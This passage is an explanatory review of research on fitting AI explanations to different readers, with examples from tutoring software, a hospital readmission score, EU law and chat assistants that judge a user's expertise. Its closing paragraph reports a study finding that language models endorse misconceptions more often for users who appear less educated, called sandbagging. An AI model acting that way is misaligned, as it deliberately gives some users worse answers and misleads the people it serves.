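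The main cause was a new list of the AI's top five moves, which more than a third of the people who saw it called useful. The list helped with three of the six predictions, where the game was continuing much as before. For the other three, the latest move had changed the game, so the list was out of date and people who relied on it made worse predictions.

On one prediction, the redesign had opposite effects on people with the two profiles, which would fit a crossover. But this was one prediction of 17, and the researchers picked out the six after comparing the results. The redesign also helped people with the Abi profile on some moves and hurt them on others, so a person's profile alone would not have shown which version to choose. Removing the list whenever it went out of date would probably have helped everyone.

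### Hints for students who don't ask why

The best case for fitting explanations to individuals comes from teaching. Khadar and colleagues observe that personal traits tend to matter when explanations teach people or tell them why they are seeing something, while studies of decision-making tend to find little effect. Cristina Conati's group at the University of British Columbia has gone furthest, by first looking for traits that mattered and then designing explanations around them.

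The group's tutoring program teaches an algorithm for problems in which several choices must satisfy a set of rules, such as timetabling exams so that no student has two at once. The program tracks how students work and gives hints to those who seem to be learning poorly, for instance by telling them that they are using the reset button too much. A student can click a button to see why she received a hint, and then read up to six pages about how the program assessed her work.

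*Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) compared 24 students who opened these explanations with 17 who received hints alone. Explanations made students trust the hints more and rate them as more helpful, but did not detectably improve learning. Students with explanations achieved 49% of the possible improvement from pre-test to post-test, compared with 45% for the others.

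Although the average did not show it, students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more with explanations, while those high in it tended to learn less (p = 0.035). This resembles the Minecraft result, in which a brief explanation helped novices and explanations slowed experts down. But the evidence is weak. The researchers tested 11 characteristics, and if none of them mattered, chance would still produce at least one result this strong about 32% of the time. They also left out six students who had never opened an explanation, but could not leave out similar students from the other group.

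Two other results suggested how to adapt the explanations. Students with a low need for cognition, who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, spent less time looking at them. Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, but weaker readers found them more confusing, presumably because the pages contained a lot of text.

Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, designed a version of the explanations for students low in both conscientiousness and need for cognition. They kept the content but opened the first page automatically with each hint. If a student closed the explanation within 27 seconds, a message described the value of reading it and asked whether she wanted to leave.

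They tested this version on 20 such students and gave 16 others the original, in which students had to ask for an explanation. Students with the new version looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for the others, and made 70% of the possible improvement on the test, compared with 20%. They also tended to find the explanations more distracting and confusing, but these differences were not significant.

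The gain in learning is surprisingly large. If students received about as many hints as in the earlier experiment, 2.6 on average, the new version added little more than a minute of reading. Most of that reading was about how the program chose its hints, not about the algorithm on the test. However, two students in the comparison group read far more than anyone else and learned very little. That group's 20% improvement was also much lower than that of either group in the earlier experiment. Some of the difference may therefore come from which students happened to be in each group, and the result needs repeating with more people.

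Even if this finding holds up, it doesn't show that the explanation has to fit the student's personality. The researchers recruited nobody with high scores on the two traits, so opening the page automatically might help all students. The earlier experiment gives some reason to expect that this would hinder conscientious students, but that result could easily be due to chance. A crossover test with both high and low scorers could settle the question.

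Bahel and colleagues also describe an experiment with a tutor for probability exercises. Each student read a one-sentence reason to follow the tutor's suggestions, which depended on whether the student mainly wanted to learn or to finish efficiently. These personalised sentences improved learning. A student's goal seems a more promising basis for an explanation than her personality, because it directly affects what would count as a good reason for her and is easier to ask about.

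### Watching what people do

A tutoring program can record which students open its explanations, so it may not need a personality test to find those who ignore them. Nine students in the comparison group never opened one. Three hadn't noticed the button, four saw no need for an explanation and two wanted to concentrate on the problem. A more visible button might have been enough for the first three, whatever their personalities.

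Behaviour also changes in ways that a fixed trait can't predict. When the first page opened automatically, students looked at it for about 5 to 40 seconds most of the first few times, but for 5 seconds or less from the fourth time onwards. Bahel and colleagues suggest that the program could stop opening the page once a student's attention declines. The program also showed some students the message asking them to stay after they had read the explanation at length and had good reason to close it.

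Khadar and colleagues similarly recommend recording how people use explanations over time, rather than measuring a few stable traits once. Such records would show what people looked at, but not how they reasoned. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked people how they used different explanations to anticipate an AI's decisions, then modelled their reasoning strategies. If someone misreads a chart of weighted factors, knowing which step went wrong would tell a designer what to change, whereas a low openness score would not.

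## One prediction, several audiences: clinician, patient and data scientist

Nimmo and colleagues advised designers to consider large groups with obvious differences rather than personal traits. Hospitals have such groups. When a program estimates how likely a patient is to return to hospital, a clinician uses the estimate to plan care, the patient has to live with the plan, and a data scientist checks that the program still works. They know different things, need the explanation for different purposes, and have different legal rights to one. They may also read the same explanation together, as when a clinician turns her screen towards the patient.

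In most of the experiments described so far, one person received an explanation and decided alone. When several people need to understand the same prediction, the designer also has to make sure that each person's explanation is consistent with the others.

### One score, three versions

Suppose Irene, who is 71, is about to go home after treatment for heart failure. A program estimates her risk of returning to hospital within 30 days at 31%. It explains the score by feature attribution, which gives each feature a weight. Adding these weights to the average patient's risk gives hers. All the figures are invented.

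| Invented figures | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average patient's risk | 18 |
| Two emergency admissions in the past six months | +9 |
| Reduced kidney function | +5 |
| Gaps in collecting prescriptions | +2 |
| Lives with a partner | −3 |
| Irene's risk | 31 |

The ward doctor has to decide whether to send a nurse to Irene's home in the first week. Her version might read: "Readmission risk 31% (average 18%). Raised mainly by two recent emergency admissions and an eGFR of 38, and slightly by gaps in prescriptions. Lowered by living with a partner. Does not use today's weight or heart scan." This adds the kidney test result and a warning about data the program does not use, and leaves out the program's exact weights. The doctor might still take "raised by" to mean that these factors are making Irene ill, although the weights only describe how the program reached its score.

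Irene's version might read: "About 3 in 10 people with records like yours come back to hospital within a month. We would like a nurse to visit you this week. Your record shows gaps in collecting your prescriptions, so please tell us if anything makes that difficult. Your recent hospital stays and your kidneys also raised the estimate." This version adds a next step and expresses the risk in a more familiar way. It drops the partner, the weights and the average. It puts the prescriptions first because Irene can do something about them, even though they had the smallest weight. Because of that order, she could easily conclude that they are the main reason for her risk and feel blamed for it.

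The data scientist would get the full table, the program's version number and the age of each test result. She might also learn that only 24% of patients who recently scored between 25% and 35% came back. That suggests the program is overestimating risk in this range, so "3 in 10" may be too high. Her version contains little about Irene's care, but the possible overestimate also matters to the clinician and the patient, and neither of their versions includes it.

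### Layers, views and rewriting

The simplest design is a single explanation with layers that people can open. Everyone first sees the 31% and the two largest factors. One click shows all four factors, and another shows the weights and the program's recent accuracy. The doctor and Irene can look at the same screen, and nobody has to decide in advance what each of them can understand.

Layers have the same weakness as Simkute's sparse screen, because people may not open the one they need. Layering is also based on the assumption that readers differ mainly in how much detail they want. But Irene needs to know what will happen next, and showing or hiding a table of weights doesn't give her that information.

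A second design gives each role its own view of the same evidence. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes how this could work. The system keeps one set of records, containing the claims, test results, assumptions and any disagreements, and draws on it to provide separate views for engineers, decision-makers and the public. Each view marks where it simplifies and links to the supporting material or to somebody who can explain it. A change in the evidence triggers a review of every view that depends on it.

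In the hospital, the finding that the program overestimates risk would therefore prompt somebody to check Irene's "3 in 10". This is a sensible safeguard but only a proposal, since Zhu and colleagues worked through hypothetical cases and did not test whether such views help people understand more.

Writing every view by hand would take too long for a hospital with thousands of patients, so a third design has a language model rewrite the same attributions for each reader. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) does this for machine-learning engineers, domain experts and people with no technical background. For each case, it runs three explanation methods and picks one using preset measures of quality. It then retrieves relevant passages from medical articles and gives everything to a language model, with instructions for the intended reader. Readers can ask follow-up questions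 in a chat.

Rewriting takes little effort, but each new text can introduce errors. The model might present "lives with a partner" as a reason for Irene's high risk, or write that collecting her prescriptions will keep her out of hospital. A designer can make such errors less likely by checking each text against a shared record.

### How XstrAI writes and checks its explanations

In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built XstrAI, a system that explains a prediction to clinicians, patients and data scientists. It starts with a fixed record of the case, called an ExplanationCard, which contains the prediction, the patient's details, the attributions, the meaning of each factor, and limits on what the text may claim. All three versions draw on this record, so they should differ only in how they present it.

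Three language-model agents then work on each version in turn:

- The Framer plans the explanation. It chooses the order of the factors, the tone, the amount of detail and any warnings.
- The Narrator writes the text from the record and the plan.
- The Reviewer compares the text with the record and either accepts it or sends it back with instructions, to the Framer, the Narrator or both.

The Reviewer runs on a different language model from the one that writes the text, to avoid a bias towards its own style. It checks that the text contains only information from the record and keeps the direction and relative size of each factor's contribution. The text must describe how the program behaves without presenting this as a diagnosis or a cause. It must not give advice on treatment or lifestyle, or predict the course of the illness, and it must suit the intended reader. The loop ends when the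 Reviewer accepts the text, or after two revisions.

In one stroke case, the Narrator wrote a patient version that listed all the main factors under a heading about why the program had predicted a stroke, but two of them, hypertension and gender, had lowered the predicted risk. This is the same mistake as giving Irene's partner as a reason for her high score. The Reviewer, an automatic check, caught it before anybody read the text. It gave the text two out of five and told the Narrator to separate the factors that raised the risk from those that lowered it.

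### What the patient versions lost

Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on 208 cases from two public datasets, one on diabetes and one on stroke. To check whether the texts were faithful, they had another language model infer from each text which way every factor had pushed the prediction, then compared its answers with the record.

The versions for clinicians and data scientists scored a perfect 1.0, while the patient versions scored 0.698. If Irene's version were typical, it would give the wrong direction for about one of her four factors, or describe that factor too vaguely for a reader to tell the right direction.

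This is surprising because the Reviewer was supposed to check direction. It may have missed the problems, or the loop may have run out of revisions. Writing for patients doesn't seem to make such problems inevitable, since a much simpler method, a single prompt that told a language model to write for a patient, produced texts that scored 0.99. Yet three other language models, acting as judges, preferred XstrAI's patient version to the best of the simpler ones about 84% of the time. Text can evidently seem well suited to patients while telling them less about which way each factor counted.

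The order of the factors also changed. In the patient versions, factors that people can act on, such as body mass index, moved up by an average of 0.6 places, while the others, such as age, moved down by 0.3. Musicco and colleagues intended this, and it may well be useful. But readers often take the first item on a list to be the most important, and Irene has no way of knowing that her list follows a different rule from the doctor's. One added sentence, such as "We have put first the things you may be able to change", would solve this.

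XstrAI simplified the language for patients, but many would still struggle to read it. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, the patient versions required about 12 years of schooling, compared with 17 for the clinicians' versions.

For data scientists, the judges preferred the single prompts to XstrAI. Musicco and colleagues think this is because data scientists mainly want all the numbers, which one dense prompt supplies. Planning and review may therefore be worthwhile only for some audiences.

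Only 15 people took part in the human evaluation, five for each audience, and each rated six explanations written for their own group. On a five-point scale, clinicians gave average ratings of 4.7 for understanding and 4.1 for trust, while the patient group gave 4.2 and 3.0. The patient group were members of the public without medical or technical training, and the explanations they read were not about their own health. The ratings are encouraging, but nobody saw a version written for another group, so the patient group might have liked the clinicians' version just as much. Participants also didn't have to answer questions about the explanations or use them to make a decision.

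### Can people tell who an explanation is for?

The same three judges could match every XstrAI text to its intended reader. The task was easy because they saw the three versions of a case together and the patient versions left out the numbers in the other two.

People found a similar task much harder in *Mind the Prompt* (2026), by Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues. Their system explains plans that divide work between robots and people, for example on a building site. It fills in a prompt with the reader's profile, a level of detail, a tone and a format, and a language model writes the explanation. Five computer scientists read 72 explanations and guessed whether each was for an AI expert, an expert in finance or administration, or a non-expert, with the option of answering that they were unsure.

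The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. Choosing a profile at random would give 33.3%.

| Intended reader | Building-site plan | Farm plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert | 44.0 | 90.0 |
| Finance or administration expert | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Non-expert | 36.7 | 23.3 |

The explanations for non-experts were recognised no more often than chance in one case and less often than chance in the other. Vázquez and colleagues conclude that the explanations for AI experts were the easiest to recognise in both cases, but in the building-site case the finance versions were easier. They suspect that technical terms from the plans, such as "Pareto optimality", made many explanations sound as though they were for AI experts.

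The prompts probably matter as well. They combined every profile with every tone, format and level of detail, so half of the non-expert explanations came from prompts that also asked for a precise, technical and formal tone. It is hardly surprising that people didn't recognise these as non-expert explanations. The result shows that naming the reader in a prompt may have little effect if the other instructions conflict with it. It is only weak evidence of how well a language model can write for non-experts when all its instructions agree.

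Whether people can tell who an explanation is for is also a weak test of how good it is. Irene doesn't need to know that her version is for patients. A text could have every sign of being written for a patient, including short words and a kind tone, and still mislead her about her prescriptions.

In a separate survey, 32 people read explanations written for their own profile. Even the amount of detail was hard to label, as 12 of the 19 experts who received the "high detail" version for the building-site plan called it a summary. Everybody then chose the tone, format and level of detail they preferred and received a new explanation to match. Of 192 ratings of these three features, 85 went up and 53 went down. Readers who choose their own version will often like it less, so explanations still need testing even when readers can adjust the settings.

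### One text for everybody

Before writing three versions of an explanation, a designer should find out how well one good version would serve all three audiences. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that explain AI predictions. Everyone saw each chart both with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The prompt asked for a text that would suit non-technical users, engineers and decision-makers, and all participants got the same text for each chart. It described what the program did, how to read the chart and what the chart showed in this case.

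The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust in the prediction by 0.26, both on five-point scales. Ratings of understanding rose for all seven charts. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most, but there was no sign that the text put off more experienced users. These results give no reason to write a separate text for each level of experience.

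Truss and colleagues asked only for ratings, so their results don't show that people actually understood more. Some of the texts may also have raised trust by advertising the system. The explanation of a heat map for finding faulty circuit boards mentioned a study in which such maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gives people a reason to trust the tool but doesn't help them judge a particular board. Of the seven charts, this one had the largest gain in rated understanding.

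By contrast, *From Tool to Agent* reported from interviews with healthcare workers that the same explanation can slow an expert down and tell a trainee too little, as the expertise reversal effect would predict. The experienced workers asked for short signals they could check against their own judgement. One radiologist wanted to know when scan quality might make the AI less reliable, and complained that at present "it's all the same" for every user. A physician recalled that the tools had been too opaque to learn from during her training, so she had to develop her judgement in other ways before she could use them.

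These accounts are plausible, but they come from only six healthcare workers and describe needs rather than results. They also show that one role can contain several audiences, since a version for "the clinician" would give the radiologist and the trainee the same explanation. In Irene's hospital, the difference between a consultant and a doctor in her first month on the ward could matter as much as the difference between a doctor and a data scientist.

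### When the versions meet

Readers talk to one another, so they may discover that their explanations differ. Suppose Irene tells the doctor that the computer flagged her prescriptions. The doctor's version lists the emergency admissions first and the prescriptions as only a slight factor. Both explanations match the record, but Irene may think the doctor hasn't read it properly, and the doctor may think Irene has misunderstood.

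Some contradictions are worse than a change of order. One version might say a factor raises the risk while another says it lowers it, or one might update overnight while the other stays the same. A shared record prevents some of these problems, but XstrAI's patient versions show that a text can drift from the record it was supposed to follow. XstrAI's Reviewer compares each version with the record but not with the other versions.

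A safer design would keep a short core that is identical for everyone. In Irene's case, the core could give the risk, the average, and all four factors in order of weight, each with an up or down arrow. Ordinary software could copy this from the record, so the language model couldn't change it. The model would write only the parts that differ, such as the nurse's visit for Irene and the kidney result for the doctor. Nobody has compared this design with fully separate versions, and some patients may find even the core too technical.

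Teams would also benefit if different versions of an explanation shared a common core. On a ward round, the pharmacist's version might list prescriptions first and the doctor's might list admissions first. The two could argue about which matters more without realising that their explanations differ only in order. Air traffic controllers face a similar difficulty when they take over from a colleague whose system has adapted to a different way of working.

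Some people receive an explanation mainly to pass it on. *From Tool to Agent* interviewed five bank employees whose system approves or refuses loans. The employees have to tell customers the decision, and customers want to know the reason and what they could change. One employee knew of two applicants in very similar situations, one approved and the other refused, and could only apologise. These employees needed an explanation they could give to customers, and understanding the system better themselves would not have been enough.

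Irene's doctor is in much the same position when Irene asks about the score. She would be better prepared if her screen showed Irene's version of the explanation beside her own. This takes very little effort, and it would also let her correct a sentence that could frighten or mislead Irene in particular.

### Two roles, or a changing one

Choosing a version by role also requires knowing each person's role. Irene might be a retired nurse. Her doctor might help to maintain the program, and need the clinician's version on the ward and the data scientist's version when working on the program. If the hospital ties each version to a type of account, both of them will sometimes get the wrong one. The obvious remedy is to label the versions and let people switch between them. Privacy limits this switching, since a data scientist may have no right to know who the patient is.

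People's needs also change as they learn. Irene may know a good deal about kidney function after her third admission, and a new doctor may need less guidance by the end of her first year. Vázquez and colleagues designed their system to change its explanations as users accept or reject them. In one demonstration, many AI experts had rejected explanations written as paragraphs, so the system switched to step-by-step lists. But it pools feedback from everyone with the same profile, so an expert who liked the paragraphs and was used to them would also get lists.

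The explanation can instead depend on the reader's question, whatever her job. *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025) does this in three steps. First, a language model identifies the type of explanation the question calls for. For example, Irene needs a contrast if she asks why her risk is higher than average, and a counterfactual if she asks what would lower her score. The system then runs a suitable explanation method, and a language model puts the result into words.

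This suits people with two roles better, because the doctor can ask a clinical question in the morning and a technical one later. However, the writing step was unreliable. In an automatic check of 170 answers, the texts scored only 25% for faithfulness to the results they were supposed to describe. Yet more than 90% of the 20 university students and researchers who tried the system responded positively when asked whether it helped them trust the AI, so readers' trust would not have revealed the problem. Chari and colleagues used language models from early 2024, and newer ones would probably do better.

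### The cost of testing every version

The crossover test with three groups and three versions has nine combinations. With 30 people in each, researchers would need 270 people, including 90 clinicians. They would also need to include cases where the prediction is wrong. Musicco and colleagues covered three of the nine combinations, with five people in each.

Each added choice multiplies the number of explanations to test. Vázquez and colleagues combined three profiles, two levels of detail, two tones and three formats, which gave 36 explanations of a single plan. A hospital may also have to repeat its tests when it retrains the risk program or changes the language model that writes the texts.

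Corrales and colleagues used a language model in place of real readers, having it answer a satisfaction questionnaire as each type of user. The average scores for the different users and explanation methods all fell between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5. These scores are hard to interpret because a simulated patient has no prescriptions to feel guilty about, as a real patient might. Even real readers' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an explanation helps them. Corrales and colleagues plan to check the scores with real people.

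Automatic checks are more useful for narrower questions. Software can compare every text with the record and flag a missing factor, a wrong number or a reversed direction. People can then concentrate on what software can't judge, such as whether Irene understands why the nurse is coming and whether the doctor notices when the score is wrong.

Some results may also hold when the language model changes. Truss and colleagues found gains of about the same size in a similar earlier experiment with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o. A hospital might therefore need only a small repeat test after each update. It could reduce the work further by starting with one carefully tested version and adding another only when a group makes worse decisions with the first.

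### What European law and aviation guidance ask for

The EU's AI Act treats the organisation that uses an AI system and the person the system affects as separate audiences. Article 13 concerns deployers, the organisations or people that use a system in their work, such as Irene's hospital. It requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output.

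Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. This applies only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The two articles therefore call for different content at different times. The hospital needs general information about the program before using it, including which kinds of patient it works badly for. A patient with a right under Article 86 would need an account of one decision after the hospital has made it. She would need to know, for instance, that the doctor considered the score along with her heart scan before deciding against a nurse's visit. A list of four weights would not be enough, because it explains only the score.

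This right might not extend to Irene. Article 86 covers most of the uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Many other medical programs count as high-risk because they are medical devices, which the Act deals with separately. So a readmission score could easily fall under Article 13 but not Article 86. Neither article requires a separate version for each level of expertise. The technical documentation that Article 11 requires providers to keep is closer to what the data scientist needs.

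The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning instead divides explanations by when they are used. Developers, certification authorities and accident investigators need explanations during development or after operations, to establish how the system works or why it failed. Pilots, controllers and other end users need them during operations. The agency asks designers to fit the detail and timing of these operational explanations to the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and to let users request more.

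This division suits the hospital quite well, because the data scientist can study the weights and the program's accuracy at her desk, while the doctor needs a few lines she can read on the ward. But aviation has no close equivalent of Irene, who has no training and is the subject of the prediction. The AI Act gives some people in her position a right to an explanation, while the aviation guidance is more specific about how to make explanations usable under pressure.

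Investigators need to know what each person actually saw. If Irene stopped taking a medicine because of something she read, the current version of her explanation might no longer contain the sentence that misled her. XstrAI keeps its drafts, reviews and final texts, so an investigator could find that sentence and check whether the Reviewer had objected to it.

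## Chat assistants that must work out who is asking

Irene's hospital can give her, her doctor and the data scientist different explanations because it knows who each of them is. A general-purpose chat assistant usually lacks that information. If Irene gets home, finds "eGFR 38" in her discharge letter and asks an assistant what it means, it may have only her question to go on, and a kidney specialist testing the assistant could type the same words.

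The two readers need quite different answers. These are invented:

| Reader | Answer to "What does an eGFR of 38 mean?" |
|---|---|
| Irene | It's an estimate of how well your kidneys filter your blood. Most healthy young adults score 90 or more, so yours are filtering much less than that. An illness can lower the score for a while, so doctors repeat the test before deciding that the problem is lasting. Ask your doctor or pharmacist before taking ibuprofen or similar painkillers, because they can harm your kidneys. |
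| Specialist | G3b if it persists beyond three months. Repeat with urine ACR, review renally cleared drugs, avoid NSAIDs. |

The two answers agree on the facts, but Irene's is longer because she needs each idea explained. The warning about painkillers matters more to her than to the specialist, who would already know it. An assistant that simplified an expert's answer only by shortening it could easily drop that warning.

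### Guess, ask, or wait for a follow-up

The assistant could guess Irene's level of expertise from her wording. This takes none of her time, but the guess could be wrong because she only copied the technical term "eGFR" from a letter. Cao and Huang (2026) point out in *Clarify User Expertise* that anyone can paste in a question full of jargon without understanding it.

In one experiment, GPT-4o read exam questions and judged how expert the person asking each one was, five times per question, with "unknown" as a possible answer. "Unknown" was the right answer, because an exam question contains hardly any information about who is asking. GPT-4o gave that answer 83% of the time on school science questions, but only 28% of the time on harder questions from 14 academic subjects. Its judgements of the same question often changed from one run to the next. Real messages may contain better clues.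 If Irene writes "the letter says my kidneys are 38, is that bad??", an assistant can reasonably guess that she isn't a kidney specialist.

Past conversations can mislead too. Cao and Huang describe a method that judged people by their earlier questions. It rated one computer science user too low because the history looked like a simple quiz, and one chemistry user too high because the history contained advanced terms. In both cases, it measured the difficulty of the questions rather than the user's understanding.

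The assistant could instead ask users how much they know about the subject, but people are often poor judges of their own knowledge. For example, the reviewers who checked online comments also rated their own understanding of the filter, and those ratings were almost unrelated to their test scores. A question that tests knowledge of the subject is more informative, but it can feel like an exam to someone like Irene, who came for an answer.

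The third option is to answer straight away and let follow-up questions correct the level. Irene can write "simpler, please", and the specialist can ask for the guideline. This is probably best for most everyday questions, because a wrong first guess takes only one more message to fix. But follow-up questions are better at fixing an answer that is too hard, which the reader can notice, than one that is too thin, which may look complete. Irene wouldn't know to ask about ibuprofen if the first answer left it out.

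### An agent that asks before it answers

Cao and Huang built an agent called PASSING that asks questions to find out what the user knows. It sorts users into the five levels of the Dreyfus model of how people acquire skills:

- A **novice** knows facts and follows rules, whatever the situation.
- An **advanced beginner** notices some features of the situation but treats everything as equally relevant.
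- A **competent** person makes a plan, uses it to filter out noise, and begins to feel responsible for the result.
- A **proficient** person sees at once what matters but still reasons step by step about what to do.
- An **expert** both sees what matters and responds to it by intuition.

PASSING fills in a form with five entries: what the user knows, what kinds of information she relies on, how she picks out what is important, how she decides, and how personally involved she is. After each reply, it updates the form and chooses the next question. Once the form is complete or it reaches its question limit, it estimates the user's level and writes the answer.

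Cao and Huang's agent chooses what to ask about, using 13 strategies, and how to phrase the question, using 8. They describe no step for deciding whether a question is worth asking. The agent learned its strategies by practising on simulated users, some of whom refused to answer. One strategy is to ask how an idea differs from a similar one, and another is to admit that the topic is difficult before asking about one small part of it.

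In their worked example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can see fainter objects. The agent asks whether she knows how light-gathering power differs from magnification. She says she thought a bigger aperture mainly helped with zooming in. The agent then asks how she would collect more rainwater, and she guesses that a wider opening would catch more rain and a bigger telescope more light. The agent rates her an advanced beginner and explains that doubling the aperture collects roughly four times as much light.

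The questions helped by revealing her mistaken belief that a bigger aperture also zooms in, and she learned something from the rainwater comparison before the answer arrived. But the assistant begins its final answer by telling her she is on the right track and never returns to magnification, so she may still hold that belief.

The form doesn't suit this conversation very well either, because the Dreyfus levels describe how people perform a skill, and the user wants to understand telescopes. The agent recorded her way of deciding as "intuitive", which is the mark of an expert in the Dreyfus model, when she was only guessing. It also recorded her as emotionally detached, based on a reply about rain.

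### How well it worked, and on whom

The researchers tested PASSING on questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects, and ARC-MCAS, a set of school science questions. GPT-4o mini simulated most of the users. Each simulated user had an assigned Dreyfus level, a list of concepts it did and didn't know, and a personality.

On MMLU-Pro, PASSING asked an average of 1.2 questions and identified the right level in 77% of conversations. On ARC-MCAS, it was right 87% of the time running on GPT-4o and 79% running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agents that didn't ask questions were right 16% to 22% of the time.

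This improvement is large, but it mainly shows that asking is better than having no information. With five equally common levels, a random guess would be right 20% of the time, and the user's question alone gave few clues because the researchers had assigned the levels themselves. A more useful comparison, which nobody tested, would be with an agent that asks everybody one fixed question, such as how familiar they are with the topic. When the researchers removed either set of strategies, accuracy was still between 66% and 77%, so much of the benefit may come from asking any sensible question.

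Ten graduate students in computer science and AI also took part. Each acted out all five levels, using a guide to what a person at that level would know and some sample replies. PASSING identified the assigned level between 56% and 77% of the time. The students rated its answers between 4.55 and 4.74 out of 5 for ease of understanding, compared with 3.26 to 3.47 for an agent that relied on past questions.

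So nobody who took part as a novice really was one. A graduate student can pretend not to know what an aperture is, but she can't judge whether an explanation would make sense to her if she really didn't know. The results are fairly good evidence that a short exchange can reveal a consistent level of knowledge, but much weaker evidence that people learn more from the answers that follow.

### Teaching the user about the assistant

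Developers could also help users understand how the assistant works. Users who understood this might check its output more carefully, regardless of how well it had judged their level.

In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed Tab, an assistant suggested up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

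Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the tool. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked, including how a language model produces suggestions and how the tool filters them. Those who saw the longer video knew more about how the tool worked. For example, 79% knew about the filtering, compared with 21% of the others.

But the people who understood the tool better wrote letters with more errors. The difference was moderately large (0.67 standard deviations) and statistically significant. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% contained a mistake, compared with 14.6% in the other group. That gap could be due to chance (p = 0.084), although they accepted significantly more faulty suggestions per word of the letter. They also tended to find the tool easier to use. The two groups asked for, accepted and edited about the same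 amount of text, and their letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

Rismani and colleagues plausibly suggest that knowing how the tool worked made people trust it too much, but there are other explanations. Only 42% of those who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in faulty suggestions per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). The longer video may also have tired people out. Five of the 24 people who watched it did not correctly answer that the tool relied on AI, while everyone in the other group did.

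Both groups did avoid many of the mistakes. Choosing suggestions at random would have led them to accept faulty ones about 40% of the time. The longer video explained where suggestions came from, but not that some would contain errors or what those errors would look like. An accurate explanation of how a system works can therefore leave out what people most need to know when they check its output.

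### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026 and argued that models need to understand people's intentions as well as their literal instructions. The new version drops most style rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, and OpenAI expects models to follow users' style preferences more closely.

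Several rules in OpenAI's Model Spec apply to guesses about expertise. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should distinguish what a user has said from what it has inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. If Irene asks for a simple explanation of her kidneys, the assistant shouldn't simplify its answers to her tax questions a month later. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the same user.

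When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should ask or state its assumption. Stating the assumption is a good compromise between guessing and asking. "I've assumed you're not medically trained" takes Irene a second to read, and the specialist can correct it in three words.

The Model Spec also says that models should help people think for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage saying that a model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or consequences she has overlooked, without treating its prediction of her decision as one she has already made. That is a reason to mention the painkillers even though Irene asked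 only what a number meant.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have, and relies more on judgement than on specific rules. It asks Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them, and to consider the goal behind a request as well as the request itself. It warns against concluding from weak evidence that a user is a child, and the same caution seems sensible when judging a user's expertise. Claude may choose what to emphasise and how to put it kindly, but must not mislead.

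These documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, so whether an assistant tailors its answers well to the person asking has to be tested.

### When the guess is wrong

In the simulated conversations, PASSING made 64 mistakes, and 52 of them placed the user at too low a level. The table shows how many of the 33 users at each level it placed correctly.

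| Assigned level | Running on GPT-4o | Running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 32 | 32 |
| Advanced beginner | 29 | 23 |
| Competent | 31 | 22 |
| Proficient | 33 | 29 |
| Expert | 12 | 23 |

With GPT-4o, it underrated 21 of the 33 experts, eight of them by two levels or more. Part of the problem may be the simulation, since GPT-4o mini may not be able to talk like an expert even when prompted to. But real experts also give short answers and leave out steps that seem obvious, as MYCIN's doctors did, and an assistant could mistake this for shallow knowledge.

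Talking down to an expert usually does little harm, since she can ask for more. The harm is greater if the assistant leaves out a detail it thinks she couldn't use. Suppose a tired nurse asks about a drug in everyday language. If the assistant takes her for a patient and tells her to consult a doctor, she doesn't get the dose limit she needs for her decision.

Overestimating the user's expertise is also risky. The specialist's answer would tell Irene to avoid NSAIDs, and she might take an ibuprofen that evening because she doesn't know it is one. For safety information, an assistant can avoid both mistakes by including the warning at every level and using a name everybody knows, which would delay a specialist by perhaps a second.

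### Worse answers for people who seem less educated

A more serious possibility is that the accuracy of the assistant's answer depends on who seems to be asking. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues found that language models were more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user appeared to have little education. They called this sandbagging.

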